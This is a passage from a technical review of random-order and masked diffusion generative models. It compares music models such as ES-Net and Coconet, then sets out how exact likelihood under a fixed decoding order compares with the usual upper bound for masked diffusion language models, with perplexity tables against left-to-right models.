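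Chi, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Music with a Self-Correcting Non-Chronological Autoregressive Model*, also found that random-order samples were the weakest. Their own model, ES-Net, adds or removes one note at a time, so it can undo a mistake. In a survey with just over 200 ratings per question, listeners ranked ES-Net first, Coconet with Gibbs sampling second and an orderless NADE last, both for quality and for similarity to Bach. At least four pitches sounded in 92 percent of time steps in the training music, 90 percent in the Gibbs samples and 76 percent in the orderless NADE samples. Chi and colleagues built the orderless NADE with a different kind of network from Coconet's, so the sampling method may not account for the whole difference.

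The orderless NADE had a better likelihood than ES-Net when restoring ten missing notes, with an approximate loss of 0.558 nats per note against 0.635. Chi and colleagues caution against comparing these figures, partly because ES-Net can reach the same piece through infinitely many sequences of additions and removals, and the calculation counts only some of them. Restoring ten notes to a nearly complete piece is also weak evidence of how a model starts from an empty score.

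### Masked diffusion language models

Researchers now use random-order training on a much larger scale in masked diffusion language models, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps. *Any-Order GPT as Masked Diffusion Model* (2025) lists NADE among the earlier any-order models and uses "masked diffusion" and "any-order autoregressive" interchangeably. *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Learned-Order Autoregressive Models* (2025) breaks the diffusion loss down by prediction order.

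The exact probability of a text under random filling is a sum over every possible order, which is far too many to compute. Researchers usually report an upper limit on the loss instead:

−ln P(x) ≤ average over orders of [sum over steps of −ln P(next token | tokens already revealed)]

To estimate the right-hand side, the evaluator hides a random share of the tokens, has the model predict them, weights the loss according to the share hidden, and repeats. *Esoteric Language Models* (2025) notes that the result equals the ordinary autoregressive loss averaged over all permutations. This average is valid because it is taken over the losses of complete orders. *Set Diffusion* (2026) shows that the limit also holds when some orders are more likely than others.

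According to *DUEL* (Turok, Schiff and colleagues, 2026), the limit has two drawbacks. It can be well above the true loss, and it describes a model that fills blanks in random order. Leading systems rarely do this because it produces worse text. LLaDA and Dream, two openly available models, instead choose positions by a fixed rule, such as filling in the blank where the model's confidence is highest.

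A fixed rule makes the exact likelihood computable because it produces only one order for a given text, so the sum over orders has a single term. The evaluator runs the generation procedure but inserts the true token at each step instead of a sampled one, then adds up the losses. This is teacher forcing in an order that the model determines as it goes.

The score is valid because the rule depends only on tokens already revealed. If the evaluator instead used the whole text to pick the order that gave it the highest probability, the probabilities could again sum to more than 1.

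Turok and colleagues compared the two scores with those of left-to-right models. The first two rows below compare MDLM, a masked diffusion model, with a left-to-right model matched in size, data and computing power. The other rows compare LLaDA-8B with Llama 3 8B, which were not matched in this way. The scores are perplexities, so lower is better.

| Test text | Left-to-right model | Masked diffusion, upper limit | Masked diffusion, exact |
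|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText (web pages) | 17.54 | 22.98 | 21.86 |
| LM1B (news) | 22.83 | 31.78 | 29.03 |
| WikiText (Wikipedia) | 7.94 | 15.29 | 14.50 |
| LAMBADA (stories) | 32.40 | 39.04 | 36.00 |
| AG News | 41.29 | 85.17 | 78.91 |

The left-to-right models lead in every row. On OpenWebText, exact scoring narrows their lead from 0.27 to 0.22 nats per token. For the larger models, exact scoring closes 46 percent of the perplexity gap on LAMBADA but only 11 percent on WikiText.

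Small differences in loss can correspond to large differences in computation. At one training budget, a masked diffusion model appeared to need about 16 times as much computation as a left-to-right model to reach the same loss when judged by the upper limit, but about 9 times as much when judged by the exact score.

The exact score produces these improvements both by removing the limit's slack and by switching to an order that suits the model better. A coherent model would show neither effect, because it would get the same loss in every order, with no slack. The gap between the two scores is therefore evidence that these language models, like Coconet, give different answers in different orders. The order that helped was also far from random, since MDLM filled blocks of four tokens, choosing the position where it was most confident within each block.

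Exact likelihoods aren't available for every method of filling blanks. *TUBE* (2026) proposes an estimate that is, on average, no higher than the true loss. Comparing it with an upper bound on the loss would show how much of a poor score might be due to looseness in the upper bound.

Order matters more when a model fills several blanks at once, because it then draws them independently. If a music model filled both frames of the two-frame source in a single step, it would pick two different pitches 98 percent of the time, although the source's two frames always match. The exact score would show the problem, because each true sequence would have a probability of 0.02 × 0.02 and so a loss of 7.82 nats instead of 3.91. The usual limit would still be 3.91, because it is calculated as if the model filled one blank at a time.

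The exact score can therefore help in choosing between ways of generating text from the same network. Turok and colleagues compared such methods using another language model to judge the finished texts. The judge gave a clear winner in 14 comparisons. Exact likelihood gave the same winner in all 14, MAUVE in 12 and generative perplexity in 8. Fourteen comparisons are too few to establish that likelihood is better than MAUVE for this purpose, but they suggest that a teacher-forced score can be a good guide to generated text when the evaluator reveals the true tokens in the order the model would follow when generating.
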